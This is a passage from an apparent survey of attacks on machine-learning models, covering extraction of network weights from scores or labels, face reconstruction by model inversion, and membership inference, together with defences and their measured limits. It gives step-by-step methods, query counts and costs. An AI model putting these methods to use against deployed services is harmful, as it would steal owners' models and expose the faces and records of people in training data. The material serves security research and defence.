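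The weight on x_2 is twice as large in magnitude as the weight on x_1. If the two had the same sign, their effects would add when both inputs change, and the last bend would be 3.0. It is 1.0, so the weights have opposite signs and are in the ratio 1 to −2. The fold passes through (0.5, 0.5), so 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 + b = 0, which gives b = 0.5.

The true values of 2, −4 and 1 are twice the recovered ones. The attacker cannot find this factor but does not need it, because halving a neuron's weights and constant, and doubling the weight the next layer gives to its output, leaves every answer of the network unchanged.

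The sign does matter, because weights of 1 and −2 with a constant of 0.5 describe the same fold as −1 and 2 with a constant of −0.5, but with the on and off sides swapped. If a layer has no more neurons than inputs, the attacker can often change this neuron's total while keeping the layer's other totals fixed. The score then changes only on the side where the neuron is on.

### From one neuron to a whole network

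Once attackers have recovered the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input. They treat that output as the input to the second layer and repeat the procedure until they reach the last layer. That layer has no folds, so they only need to solve linear equations to recover it.

This works only if the attacker can tell which folds belong to the first layer. A first-layer fold is straight, so any two points on it give the same ratios between the weights. A deeper fold changes direction wherever it crosses one from an earlier layer, so points on it give inconsistent ratios, and the attacker sets them aside for later. Small errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third, so they refined each layer before moving to the next.

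One attack recovered a digit-reading network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. On every possible input, the copy's score was within about 0.00000003 of the original's. The attack used about 30 times the theoretical minimum of 100,480 queries, which is one per parameter because each parameter has 64 bits and each answer carries at most 64 bits. A deeper network with 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries.

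Wide layers, which have more neurons than inputs, were much harder to recover because the attack had to try every combination of signs. Each extra neuron doubled the number of combinations, so a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256, far more than any computer could test. This growth is exponential, unlike polynomial growth, in which doubling the size of a problem multiplies the work by a fixed factor, such as eight.

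Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this obstacle in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). A network's output tends to change faster on a neuron's on side, so their method compared the two sides at many points on the same fold. On an image classifier with about 1.2 million parameters and eight hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output), it found the signs in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, without searching through sign combinations.

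All of this relies on very precise scores. If the service in the example rounded to one decimal, every score in the table would be 0.6 and every bend would be zero. The attacker could get around this by taking a step of 1 instead of 0.01. Changing x_1 would then give scores of 1.9 and 0.3, and the bend would again be 1.0. This works only if the larger step does not cross another fold, so rounding is a greater obstacle in networks whose folds lie close together.

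*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports a similar effect in a network with smooth curves instead of folds. In a test on a single network, rounding to four decimals reduced the attack's score for recovering the directions of the weights to 0.33, but increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.30 raised it to 0.92.

Owners can also defend a network by changing how they train it. TraintoDefend, which makes neurons' weights more alike, was for a time the only defence that researchers believed effective against these attacks. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an adaptive attack that accounts for this similarity when it groups its measurements.

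### Finding folds when the service returns only a label

Labels don't reveal the network's slopes, so an attacker who crosses a fold inside the region labeled "dog" gets the answer "dog" on both sides. The attacker can observe only a change of label, which happens at the decision boundary. But the boundary of a ReLU network is also made of flat pieces, and it bends where it crosses a fold.

Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2024. It recovered networks with up to about 100,000 parameters within several hours on a single processor core. Networks can have many parameters but very few neurons, because each neuron in the first layer has a separate weight for every input. By a later count, the deep networks in these experiments had at most four hidden neurons. The method also worked only for networks with a single output, and its computing cost grew in proportion to

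n · 2^(n² + n + k)

where n is the number of neurons and k the number of hidden layers. With four neurons in two layers, this comes to about 17 million. With ten neurons it is about 5 × 10^34.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with a walk along the boundary. The attacker starts with two inputs that have different labels and uses binary search to find a point on the boundary between them. The attacker then finds a second boundary point nearby and continues in a straight line through both. The line stays on the boundary until the boundary bends, which happens at a point on some neuron's fold. The attacker detects the bend because the labels around the line no longer change where they should.

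In the two-input example, suppose the attacker finds bends at (−0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1). They lie on the line x_1 − 2x_2 + 0.5 = 0, which gives the same weights as the exact scores did. Two points would be enough to draw the line, but the third confirms that all three belong to the same neuron.

With three inputs, a first-layer fold is a plane, and the boundary crosses it along a line. The attacker finds that line by measuring the tilt of the boundary on each side of the bend. Many planes contain the line, so the attacker needs a second line from the same fold to determine the right one. Lines from two different neurons almost never lie in one plane, so the attacker can sort the bends by neuron by checking whether their lines do. The same geometry applies to an image with thousands of inputs.

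To find a neuron's sign, the attacker follows the boundary away from a bend in both directions and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a neuron in a later layer. That bend usually comes sooner on the side where the neuron is on, because its changing output also affects later neurons. A single comparison is often wrong, so the attacker repeats it. If 55% of comparisons give the right sign, the attacker needs about 1,000 of them to be 99% confident.

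Carlini and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. They recovered most weights to at least 18 bits of precision, or about one part in 260,000. The earlier label-only method would have taken 2^256 steps just to search for the signs.

But the experiment wasn't a complete attack using only queries. Carlini and colleagues calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's weights instead of measuring it with queries, and they assumed that the earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. They also left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they estimated at weeks for a simple version of the attack. The experiment is good evidence that the boundary's shape determines the weights, but weak evidence about what an outsider could do in practice.

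### The dispute over polynomial time

The attack can recover a neuron only if the attacker finds inputs that switch it on and off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this becomes unrealistic as networks get deeper. In trained networks, they found neurons that stayed on, or stayed off, through very many queries. The attacker can ignore neurons that are always off, since they contribute nothing to the answer. But a neuron that is always on affects every answer without producing a fold the attacker can find.

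One such neuron can stop the whole attack, because the attacker needs its weights to calculate the input to the next layer, and leaving it out introduces errors that spoil the later steps. The attacker could keep searching for an input that switches the neuron off, but there may be no such input. Ito and colleagues found that even when one exists, the number of queries needed to find it can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

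Carlini and colleagues had treated neurons that seldom switch between active and inactive as rare. Their claim that the attack runs in polynomial time holds if every neuron that matters switches often enough for an attacker to observe it, and the disagreement is about how often trained networks meet that condition.

Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy they call cross-layer extraction. A neuron that is always on behaves like a weighted sum. If the neuron in the example never switched off, it would always add x_1 − 2x_2 + 0.5 to the score. Neurons in the next layer receive this sum along with their other inputs, so the attacker can work out its effect from their folds. The resulting copy matches the original except on the extremely rare inputs that would switch the neuron off, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

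### Sorting bends, finding signs and guessing the architecture

In August 2026, Chen, Tang and colleagues estimated in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that the 2024 method would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, to sort 100,000 bends for the first layer of the 935,370-parameter classifier. Their method recovered that layer in 6.4 hours. It calculates an approximate set of weights from each bend and checks whether two sets point in nearly the same direction, which is much faster than testing whether two large geometric pieces fit together.

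They still used the classifier's weights to find the bends, but on smaller networks they used labels alone. One had 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, and another was LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for reading handwritten characters. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, to every patch of an image. The attacker can therefore combine bends from different places in the image to work out the same weights.

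| Part recovered from labels | Queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of the 64-input network | 21 million | 0.05 |
| Second layer | 1.8 billion | 4.2 |
| 26 of the 64 neurons in the third layer | 4.9 billion | 6.6 |
| Both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion | 12.7 |

The results for the 64-input network do not include the neurons' signs. For LeNet-5, the largest error in any recovered weight was about 10^−11. An earlier attack had recovered the same layers from exact scores with about 164 million queries, so the attack using only labels needed about 13 times as many.

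Ito, Miura and Todo pointed out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026) that Carlini and colleagues had also used access to the weights when they tested sign recovery on trained networks. A later version of the 2024 paper included a complete attack that used only labels, but on a network with artificially constructed weights.

Ito and colleagues' method finds each neuron's sign by comparing the recovered weights with the tilts of the boundary that the attacker has already measured on each side of a bend, so it doesn't need to walk along the boundary. The similarity varies more on the side where the neuron is on. About 50 bends per neuron are usually enough, compared with 100 to 1,000 for the walking method, and the attacker normally has those bends already. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method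 found 506 of 510 signs correctly in the second to fifth layers, leaving out neurons that were always on or off.

They used this method for what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each and classified digits or clothing. The method aims at exact recovery, but the copies still made some errors, giving the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

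Most earlier attacks also assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, including the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover these numbers by trial and error. If the attacker guesses 20 neurons for a layer that has 16, the weights recovered for the next layer end in four zeros. Their experiments used exact scores. For attacks that see only labels, Carlini and colleagues suggested counting the groups of bends in each layer, but Shen and colleagues note that nobody had demonstrated this in a complete attack on a deep network.

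In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered the architecture of convolutional layers from labels as well as from exact scores. A neuron in such a layer takes input from only one patch of the image, so its weights for the rest of the image are zero. The pattern of zeros shows how large the patches are and how far apart they lie. Liu and colleagues identified the convolutional architecture of every network they tested, with only a few extra queries. An owner who returns only labels therefore can't rely on a secret architecture to protect a convolutional network.

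### The distance from deployed networks

The 935,370-parameter classifier is the largest network in these label-only experiments, and no one has recovered all of it from labels alone. It was correct on only 52% of test images, while the best networks reach 99.5% on the same task. The classifier that Jagielski and colleagues copied approximately, which was trained on Instagram images, is about 200 times as large. Large language models have billions of parameters and usually use smooth functions and other components that these attacks do not cover, although a different method has recovered one layer of some commercial models. Schneier on Security's *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* called the 2023 attack on exact scores "much more theoretical than practical", and the label-only attacks are further from practical use.

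Limited precision is another obstacle. The attacks assume that the network calculates with high precision, typically 64 bits, but many deployed networks use 16 bits or fewer. They also assume that the service accepts any number as an input. Chen and colleagues' 2026 results imply about 50 rounds of binary search for each measurement of the boundary's tilt. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels per colour, so the search reaches neighbouring levels after only eight rounds. A service that accepts only such files would probably stop the attack in its present form, even if it returned exact scores.

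The number of queries may be the greatest obstacle for an attacker who has to pay for them. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, recovering LeNet-5's convolutional layers would cost about $82,000 from exact scores and about $1 million from labels. These layers have 2,572 parameters, and anyone with labelled images of digits could train a similar network in minutes.

Attacking the 935,370-parameter classifier would cost much more. Chen and colleagues used about 6,000 queries per bend on the second layer of their 64-input network. An image with 3,072 inputs has 48 times as many directions to measure, which suggests roughly 290,000 queries per bend. If the attack needed a million bends, the figure Carlini and colleagues used to estimate the sorting time, it would take about 290 billion queries and cost about $145 million.

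These prices do not apply to a model that runs on the attacker's own device. Companies sometimes ship a model inside an app and try to hide its weights, but they cannot easily charge for queries or limit them. The attacker then needs only computing time to make billions of queries. Chen and colleagues' attack on LeNet-5 took less than 13 hours.

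## Reconstructing faces from a face recogniser

A model's weights are its owner's secret, but its training records often describe other people, and model inversion attacks those people's privacy. The first attacks inferred a single medical fact about a patient, and later ones reconstructed pictures of faces.

### Inferring a patient's genes from a drug dose

In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues used a model that recommends a starting dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to infer patients' genetic markers. The model was a linear regression, which adds up weighted features such as the patient's demographic details, medical history and markers. They assumed the attacker knew the patient's dose, every feature except one marker, how common each variant of that marker is, and how far the model's predictions usually fall from the real dose.

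The attacker tries each variant and checks how well the model's prediction fits the patient's dose. If a patient takes 25 mg a week and the model's typical error is 5 mg, the attacker multiplies each variant's frequency by e^(−d²/(2 × 5²)), where d is the gap in mg between the predicted dose and the actual 25 mg.

| Variant | How common it is | Predicted dose | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
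| A | 60% | 35 mg | 0.081 | 21% |
| B | 30% | 28 mg | 0.251 | 64% |
| C | 10% | 20 mg | 0.061 | 15% |

Three queries raised the probability of variant B from 30% to 64%. On the real model, the method predicted a marker almost as accurately as a linear model trained on the original data to predict it.

Some of this leak would exist without the model, because anyone with data on other patients could learn how doses correlate with variants and apply that to a patient who never contributed a record. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), measured how much being in the training data adds to the risk. They attacked decision trees on BigML, built from surveys that asked about infidelity and pornography. The 2014 method would wrongly conclude almost 60% of the time that a respondent had watched a pornographic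 video in the past year. A new version also used the number of training records on each path of the tree, which BigML supplied with its downloadable models. It produced no false positives for people in the training data, but was much less precise for people outside the training data.

### From a name to a face

Trying every value works for a marker with three variants but not for a photograph. Fredrikson and colleagues trained face recognisers on black-and-white pictures of 40 people, each with about 10,304 pixels. Their attack starts from a blank picture x and repeatedly changes it to reduce the cost

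c(x) = 1 − (the score for the target's name)

At each step, the attack computes the gradient of this cost and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. It stops when the score is high enough or when 100 steps bring no improvement.

With white-box access, the attack on the simplest recogniser, a logistic regression with 40 classes, took 1.4 seconds and fewer than six steps on average. Two recognisers with hidden layers took about 11 and 21 minutes. An attacker with only query access has to estimate each gradient from the scores, which takes about two queries per pixel, or 20,600 per step. This took about a minute on the simplest recogniser and produced pictures that looked the same as those from the white-box attack. On the other two it would have taken 50 to 80 days. Tramèr and colleagues later quoted 20,600 queries per face for this attack, but that figure matches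 a single step, so the total for the simplest recogniser was probably nearer 115,000.

To find out whether the pictures were recognisable, Fredrikson and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare each one with five photographs. The workers had to pick the same person or say that the person was absent. For the simplest recogniser, they were right 75% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, and when the person was present they picked the right face up to 87% of the time. "Skilled" workers reached almost 95%, but workers counted as skilled only if they had answered at least 75% of questions correctly, which partly explains the higher figure. The other two recognisers gave blurrier pictures and worse results, but these were still at least twice as good as guessing.

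Fredrikson and colleagues then rounded the simplest recogniser's scores. When they rounded to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no picture. This is probably because a blank picture scores about 1/40, or 0.025, for each of 40 people, which rounds to zero. The score still rounds to zero after a tiny change to any pixel, so the attacker measures no slope and never leaves the starting point.

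They concluded that a service could return scores useful for many purposes and still resist reconstruction, but wrote that they had not evaluated whether attackers could adapt. Advice to return less information still became common. AI Village, a community that works on machine learning security, tells developers in its slides to give users the "bare minimum amount of information" and lists the 2015 paper as further reading.

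But rounding the recogniser's scores stopped this attack by flattening the gradients it followed. Pictures that resembled the target still scored highly, so an attacker who could find such pictures another way would not need the gradients.

### Searching among realistic faces

Even an attacker with exact gradients often gets only a blurry image from a deeper network, because many pixel arrangements score highly for a given name and few of them look like a face.

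*The Secret Revealer*, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues published in 2020, avoids this by limiting the search to plausible faces. Its abstract notes that earlier attempts to invert even simple neural networks had failed to produce convincing results. The attacker first collects public photographs of other people and trains a generative adversarial network, or GAN, on them. A GAN contains a generator, which turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those pictures from real ones. Once the generator is good at fooling the discriminator, almost any z gives a believable face. The attacker then looks for the z that maximises

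log P(name | G(z))

where G(z) is the generated face and P is the recogniser's confidence that it shows the target. Changing z changes the whole face, for example its age or the shape of its jaw, so the search no longer gets lost among meaningless pixels.

The generator also adds details that did not come from the recogniser. Suppose a recogniser identifies an employee mainly by a narrow face and heavy eyebrows. The reconstruction will have those features, but its skin, teeth and ears will come from what the generator learned from other people's faces. The picture can look like a photograph of a real person, and the attacker cannot tell which parts of it match the employee.

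### Two attacks that need only labels

Fredrikson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that recovering a face from a name "would seem impossible" if the service returned only a label. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022), Kahla, Chen and colleagues recovered faces from labels alone with a method called BREP-MI, which assumes that the most typical pictures of a person lie far from the decision boundary.

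The attacker generates random faces until the recogniser gives one of them the target's name. This first face usually looks little like the target. The attacker then tests N points on a small sphere around its z and notes which directions, u_1 to u_m, lead to a different name. The next move is away from their average:

new z = z − α · (u_1 + … + u_m) / N

where α sets the size of the step. For example, with two numbers in z, the attacker might test one point to the right, one to the left, one above and one below. If the points to the right and above return other names, the sum is (1, 1), and the attacker moves down and to the left. If a move loses the target's name, the attacker undoes it and tests new points. When every point on the sphere returns the target's name, the attacker enlarges the sphere and starts again. The result is the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the target's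 region.

Kahla and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier this direction approaches the true gradient as the sphere grows. For a deep network, a larger sphere improves the estimate only up to a point, because its decision boundary is curved.

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) used a different method in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*. In their attack, LOKT, they trained a surrogate model on the recogniser's labels and then inverted the surrogate, whose gradients they could compute exactly.

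LOKT trains the surrogate on generated faces. If the attacker instead used public photographs labelled by the recogniser, there would be hardly any training examples for some targets, because few strangers resemble them. LOKT's generator takes a name and random numbers, and is meant to produce a face the recogniser would give that name. The attacker sends each generated face to the recogniser and trains the surrogate on the label it returns. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to improve the generator, which gradually produces faces for every name.

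Labels contain no confidence scores, so it's less obvious why the surrogate should be most confident about the same faces as the recogniser. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that networks learn general patterns first, so both become confident about faces that clearly show a person's usual features. In their tests, faces that scored highly on the surrogate rarely scored low on the recogniser.

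*Stealthy Shield Defense* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared both attacks with three that use full scores. The recognisers used two network designs, IR-152 and VGG-16, and were trained on the celebrity collections CelebA and FaceScrub. The attackers' public faces came from FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs from Flickr. The table shows how often a separate classifier, trained on the same private faces, identified a reconstruction as the target.

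| Attack | What it receives | IR-152, CelebA | IR-152, FaceScrub | VGG-16, FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2FMI | Scores | 5.8% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Mirror | Scores | 18.0% | 55.2% | 29.0% |
| RLBMI | Scores | 44% | – | – |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 26.8% | 50.6% | 28.2% |
| LOKT | Labels | 50.2% | 90.2% | 75.8% |

BREP-MI did about as well as Mirror, and LOKT did better than every attack that used scores. Labels can't contain more information than scores, because anyone who has the scores can find the label by picking the highest. In this comparison, the choice of attack therefore mattered more than whether the recogniser returned labels or scores. The attacks also used different generators, which may account for some of the difference in results.

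The table omits query counts because Zhuang and colleagues do not give them. Nguyen and colleagues report that LOKT used fewer queries than BREP-MI. LOKT also queries the service only while training its surrogates. After that, the attacker can use their own computer to reconstruct the faces of any number of the people, so a limit on queries no longer stops them.

### Changing the scores to hide the picture

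Zhuang and colleagues made this comparison to test a defence that changes the recogniser's answers after it has computed them. It aims to reduce the conditional mutual information

I(X; Ŷ | Y)

where X is the picture, Ŷ the predicted name and Y the true one. This measures how much the answer reveals about which picture of a person someone sent, beyond whose picture it was. If every picture of Alice received the same answer, an attacker couldn't tell a good likeness from a bad one.

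The owner stores the average answer for real photographs of each person. When a picture arrives, the defence picks a name at random, strongly favouring the most likely ones, and moves the answer towards the stored average for that name. It limits the total change to ε × H, where ε is a setting and H is the entropy of the original answer, a measure of its uncertainty.

For example, in a recogniser with three people and ε = 0.35, a clear photograph with scores of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) has an entropy of about 0.15, so the scores can change by at most 0.05 in total. An attacker's rough face might get (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), with an entropy of 1.01 and a limit of 0.35. At the setting Zhuang and colleagues used, the defence would randomly select the second person about 37% of the time. If that person's stored average is (0.02, 0.96, 0.02), the scores become about (0.27, 0.58, 0.15), which gives the wrong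 label. Like Prediction Poisoning, the defence mostly distorts uncertain answers.

| Attack | IR-152, CelebA: before and after | IR-152, FaceScrub: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 18.0% → 3.2% | 55.2% → 32.2% |
| RLBMI | 44% → 21% | – |
| BREP-MI | 26.8% → 1.8% | 50.6% → 9.2% |
| LOKT | 50.2% → 1.2% | 90.2% → 15.8% |

These are large reductions, especially for the two label-only attacks. Defences that alter the recogniser's training were much less effective against LOKT, and the best of them only lowered its success on CelebA to 30.8%. For honest users, accuracy on FaceScrub fell from 98.2% to 97.0%, but on CelebA it fell from 92.1% to 87.1%, which means over 60% more mistakes.

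None of these attackers adapted to the defence. Zhuang and colleagues describe an attack that would, in which someone sends the same picture many times and counts the answers. Because the defence draws a new name each time, the counts reveal the original scores. For the rough face above, about 60.4% of answers would move towards the first person, 36.6% towards the second and 3.0% towards the third. The defence draws each name with a probability proportional to e^(score/0.1), so the attacker can calculate

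0.1 × ln(60.4/36.6) = 0.05 and 0.1 × ln(60.4/3.0) = 0.30

These are the gaps between the first score and the other two. The three scores must add up to one, so they are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15.

Zhuang and colleagues propose preventing this by deriving the random draw from the picture itself, so that the same picture always gets the same answer. A hash that gives similar pictures the same value would also cover slightly modified copies. They tested neither the attack nor this remedy, so the figures in the table apply only to attackers who use the altered answers as given.

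### Blurring the boundary when the service returns only a label

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a defence for services that return only a label. The service adds random noise to each of several copies of a picture and returns the name chosen by majority vote across the copies. Small changes to the picture then rarely change the label, so the points BREP-MI tests give less information about where to move.

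Without the defence, BREP-MI succeeded against 73% of targets. With 100 copies and a noise level of 0.1, it succeeded against 4%, but the recogniser's accuracy fell from 100% to 59%. At a noise level of 0.03, accuracy stayed at 100%, but the attack still succeeded against 44%. Using 100 copies also means the service has to run the recogniser 100 times for each query. With ten copies at the higher noise level, the attack succeeded against 6% of targets, and accuracy was slightly worse than with 100 copies.

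The accuracy figures probably understate the harm to users. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on one photograph per person, the one the recogniser identified with the highest confidence. Noise is least likely to change the result for those photographs. A photograph taken in poor light would be more likely to get the wrong name, so "no loss" at the lower noise level may not hold for ordinary photographs.

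Jin and colleagues tested only BREP-MI, at its recommended settings. They did not test an attacker who starts with larger spheres to reach beyond the area where the label stays constant, or one who uses LOKT, which doesn't follow the boundary. The vote still divides faces into regions, one for each person, and it is unknown how well those regions hide a person's appearance from such attackers.

The same defence gave modest protection against guessing a single attribute. Jin and colleagues built a model that recommends insulin to people with a body mass index above 33.4, so a recommendation reveals that the user's index exceeds this figure. With strong noise, some people up to 1.0 below the threshold also got a recommendation. This makes the limit an observer learns slightly less exact, but the model gave no answer for 11% of users.

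### Do the reconstructions resemble anyone?

Most success rates for these attacks, including those in the comparison by Zhuang and colleagues, come from a second classifier trained on the same private faces as the attacked model. An attack counts as a success if this classifier identifies the reconstruction as the intended person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that many of these successes are images that fool both classifiers without resembling the person.

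Such pictures are an unusual kind of adversarial example, because they look like somebody else but the classifier still recognises the target. An attack that only raises the target's score easily finds them, and they often fool other classifiers trained on the same task and data.

Ho and colleagues showed each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a Google model that reads images and text, alongside four real photographs of the target, and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. In one experiment, the usual classifier accepted 89% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected, but fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers paired with random names. The gap is striking, but the strangers are an easy control because they rarely look anything like the named person, whereas a failed reconstruction may have captured a few of the target's real features.

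They applied the test to 27 combinations of attack, recogniser and public images. Many attacks on FaceScrub did far worse under it. For example, a white-box attack called PPA, with a generator trained on FFHQ, dropped from 91.4% to 28.4% on one recogniser. The attacks in the next table all target a VGG-16 recogniser trained on CelebA, and the generators for the three white-box attacks were trained on images of other people in CelebA.

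| Attack | Access | Accepted by the usual classifier | Accepted by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLGMI | White-box | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| LOMMA | White-box | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| KEDMI | White-box | 73.1% | 69.5% |
| BREP-MI | Labels only | 80.9% | 72.9% |

The objection therefore weakens the highest claims, but it does not make label-only access an effective defence. BREP-MI's result fell by only eight points, and when scored by Gemini it did about as well as attacks with full access to the weights.

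Gemini also makes mistakes. Ho and colleagues compared its answers with human judgements of 215 reconstructions, after discarding those on which people disagreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the pictures that people had accepted. Ho and colleagues report two figures, 22.9% and 15.1%, for how often it accepted pictures that people had rejected. The usual classifier accepted 43.7% of those. If Gemini made errors at those rates throughout, the true success rate of PPA would be about 8% to 17% instead of 28%, while BREP-MI's would stay around 70%. These corrections are rough because the error rates probably vary between attacks.

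The tests also show that success depends heavily on the images used to train the generator. PLGMI's success rate, as judged by Gemini, fell from 73.7% to 48.5% when its generator was trained on FFHQ instead of other CelebA faces. For another attack, IFGMI, Ho and colleagues replaced FFHQ with MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works of art. Its success rate fell from 34.5% to 1.6%, though the usual classifier still accepted 72.5% of the pictures. The recogniser was the same each time, so a test with one set of public images can be a poor guide to what an attacker with another set could do.

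Some evidence for the defence by Zhuang and colleagues doesn't depend on the usual classifier. They also used a face-recognition network trained on a different collection to measure how far each reconstruction was from the nearest real photograph. For LOKT on CelebA, the distance rose from 0.93 to 1.61, so the reconstructions became less like the targets. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) recommends combining measures in this way, because no single one establishes that an inversion has succeeded.

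### A likeness is not a training photograph

Kahla and colleagues define their goal as recovering a representative point of a class, and the workers in the 2015 study compared reconstructions with photographs outside the recogniser's training set. These tests measure whether the attacker has learned what someone looks like, not whether the attacker has recovered the background, clothing or expression in a particular picture.

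The privacy harm from a reconstructed likeness depends on what the class contains. Ho and colleagues also tested a classifier of dog breeds, and Gemini accepted 74.6% of the reconstructions, but a typical picture of a beagle exposes nobody. In a face recogniser each class is one person, so a typical picture of the class is a portrait of that person. A celebrity's portrait adds nothing to what a search engine would show, but a portrait of someone who appears in a police or hospital system and has no public photographs could let a stranger recognise them.

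An attacker who wants the training photographs themselves needs a model that stores training examples, such as the kernel logistic regressions from which Tramèr and colleagues recovered individual handwritten digits.

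## Detecting training records when confidence scores are hidden

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a given record was in a model's training data. It works because models often behave differently on records they were trained on. A hospital's model might give a confidence score of 0.98 to a patient in its training data and 0.71 to a similar patient who isn't. The difference tends to be largest when a model overfits, meaning it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

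The attacker doesn't know in advance how high a score must be to show that a record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this by training "shadow models" that imitate the target, using similar data. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so they can label its answers "in" or "out" and train a second classifier to tell the two apart. They then apply that classifier to the target's answers. A simpler attack may be enough, because *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reports that comparing each record with a single threshold came surprisingly close to the same accuracy.

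Shokri and colleagues attacked models they had trained on Google's and Amazon's services, using equal numbers of training records and new records. One Google model, which sorted shoppers into 100 styles, was right about 99.9% of the time on its training data but only 66% on new shoppers. Of the records the attack identified as training data, 93.5% were. When Google's service sorted the same shoppers into only two styles, the model was 98.4% accurate on new ones, and the attack did no better than guessing. Overfitting didn't fully explain the leakage, because an Amazon model with a wider gap between training and test accuracy leaked less than the Google model.

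### What shorter answers did to the attack

Shokri and colleagues then trained their own networks and returned less information with each answer. The last row of the table instead covers regularisation, a change to training that penalises large weights to reduce overfitting. Randomly guessing whether a record was in the training data would be right 50% of the time.

| What the owner did | Attack accuracy, shoppers | Attack accuracy, hospital stays |
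|---|---|---|
| Returned all 100 scores | 92% | 83% |
| Returned the top three scores | 92% | 83% |
| Returned only the top score, with its label | 89% | 82% |
| Rounded scores to one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| Returned the label alone | 66% | 73% |
| Returned all scores, with moderate regularisation | 77% | 66% |

Rounding the scores or returning only the top k classes made almost no difference. Removing the scores helped much more, but regularisation protected the hospital records even better, although the service still returned every score. Regularisation also made both networks slightly more accurate on new records. Stronger regularisation left the attack little better than guessing, but the hospital network's accuracy fell from 55% to 35%.

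A single label can reveal membership because an overfitted model makes fewer mistakes on its training data. In the "gap attack", the attacker calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

If the two networks classified all their training records correctly, this formula gives 67% for shoppers and 72.5% for hospital stays. These figures nearly match the label-only results in the table, so the attack by Shokri and colleagues probably got little information from a label beyond whether it was correct.

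### MemGuard's misleading scores

An owner who wants to keep returning scores can try to stop them from revealing whether a record was in the training data. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) adds carefully chosen noise to the scores, which can fool the classifier the attacker uses to infer membership. The owner trains their own membership classifier and looks for the smallest change to each answer that makes this classifier completely unsure while keeping the top label the same.

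Suppose a record's true scores are (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), and the owner's classifier gives a 90% chance that the record was in the training data. For (0.80, 0.12, 0.08) it gives 50%, so MemGuard can add noise that turns the first set of scores into the second. The target is 50% because an attacker who knew that the noise produced wrong conclusions could reverse them. The total change is 0.17 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.34. If the owner allows an average change of 0.20, MemGuard alters the scores with a probability of 0.20/0.34, or 59%. Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker, because MemGuard bases the random draw on a hash of the query, as Zhuang and colleagues later proposed for face recognisers.

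Without MemGuard, the best attack on a classifier of people's movements was 81% accurate at telling whether a record was in the training data. When MemGuard changed the confidence scores by an average total of about 0.8, the accuracy of every attack Jia and colleagues tried fell to 50%. Two of these attacks were adaptive. One rounded the altered scores, and the other trained on scores altered in the same way.

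None of these attackers used only the label, which MemGuard never changes. The classifier accuracies that Jia and colleagues report show roughly how well the gap attack would have done.

| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap attack, calculated | Best score attack without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements | 100.0% | 60.3% | 69.8% | 81.1% |
| Hospital stays | 99.98% | 51.6% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
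| Tissue images | 99.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% | 63.3% |

On two of the three datasets, the attacker would have lost nothing by ignoring the scores.

### Measuring confidence without seeing it

The gap attack can't distinguish a training record from a new one that the model also classifies correctly. To tell these apart, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues measured how much an input has to change before the model labels it differently (*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, 2020).

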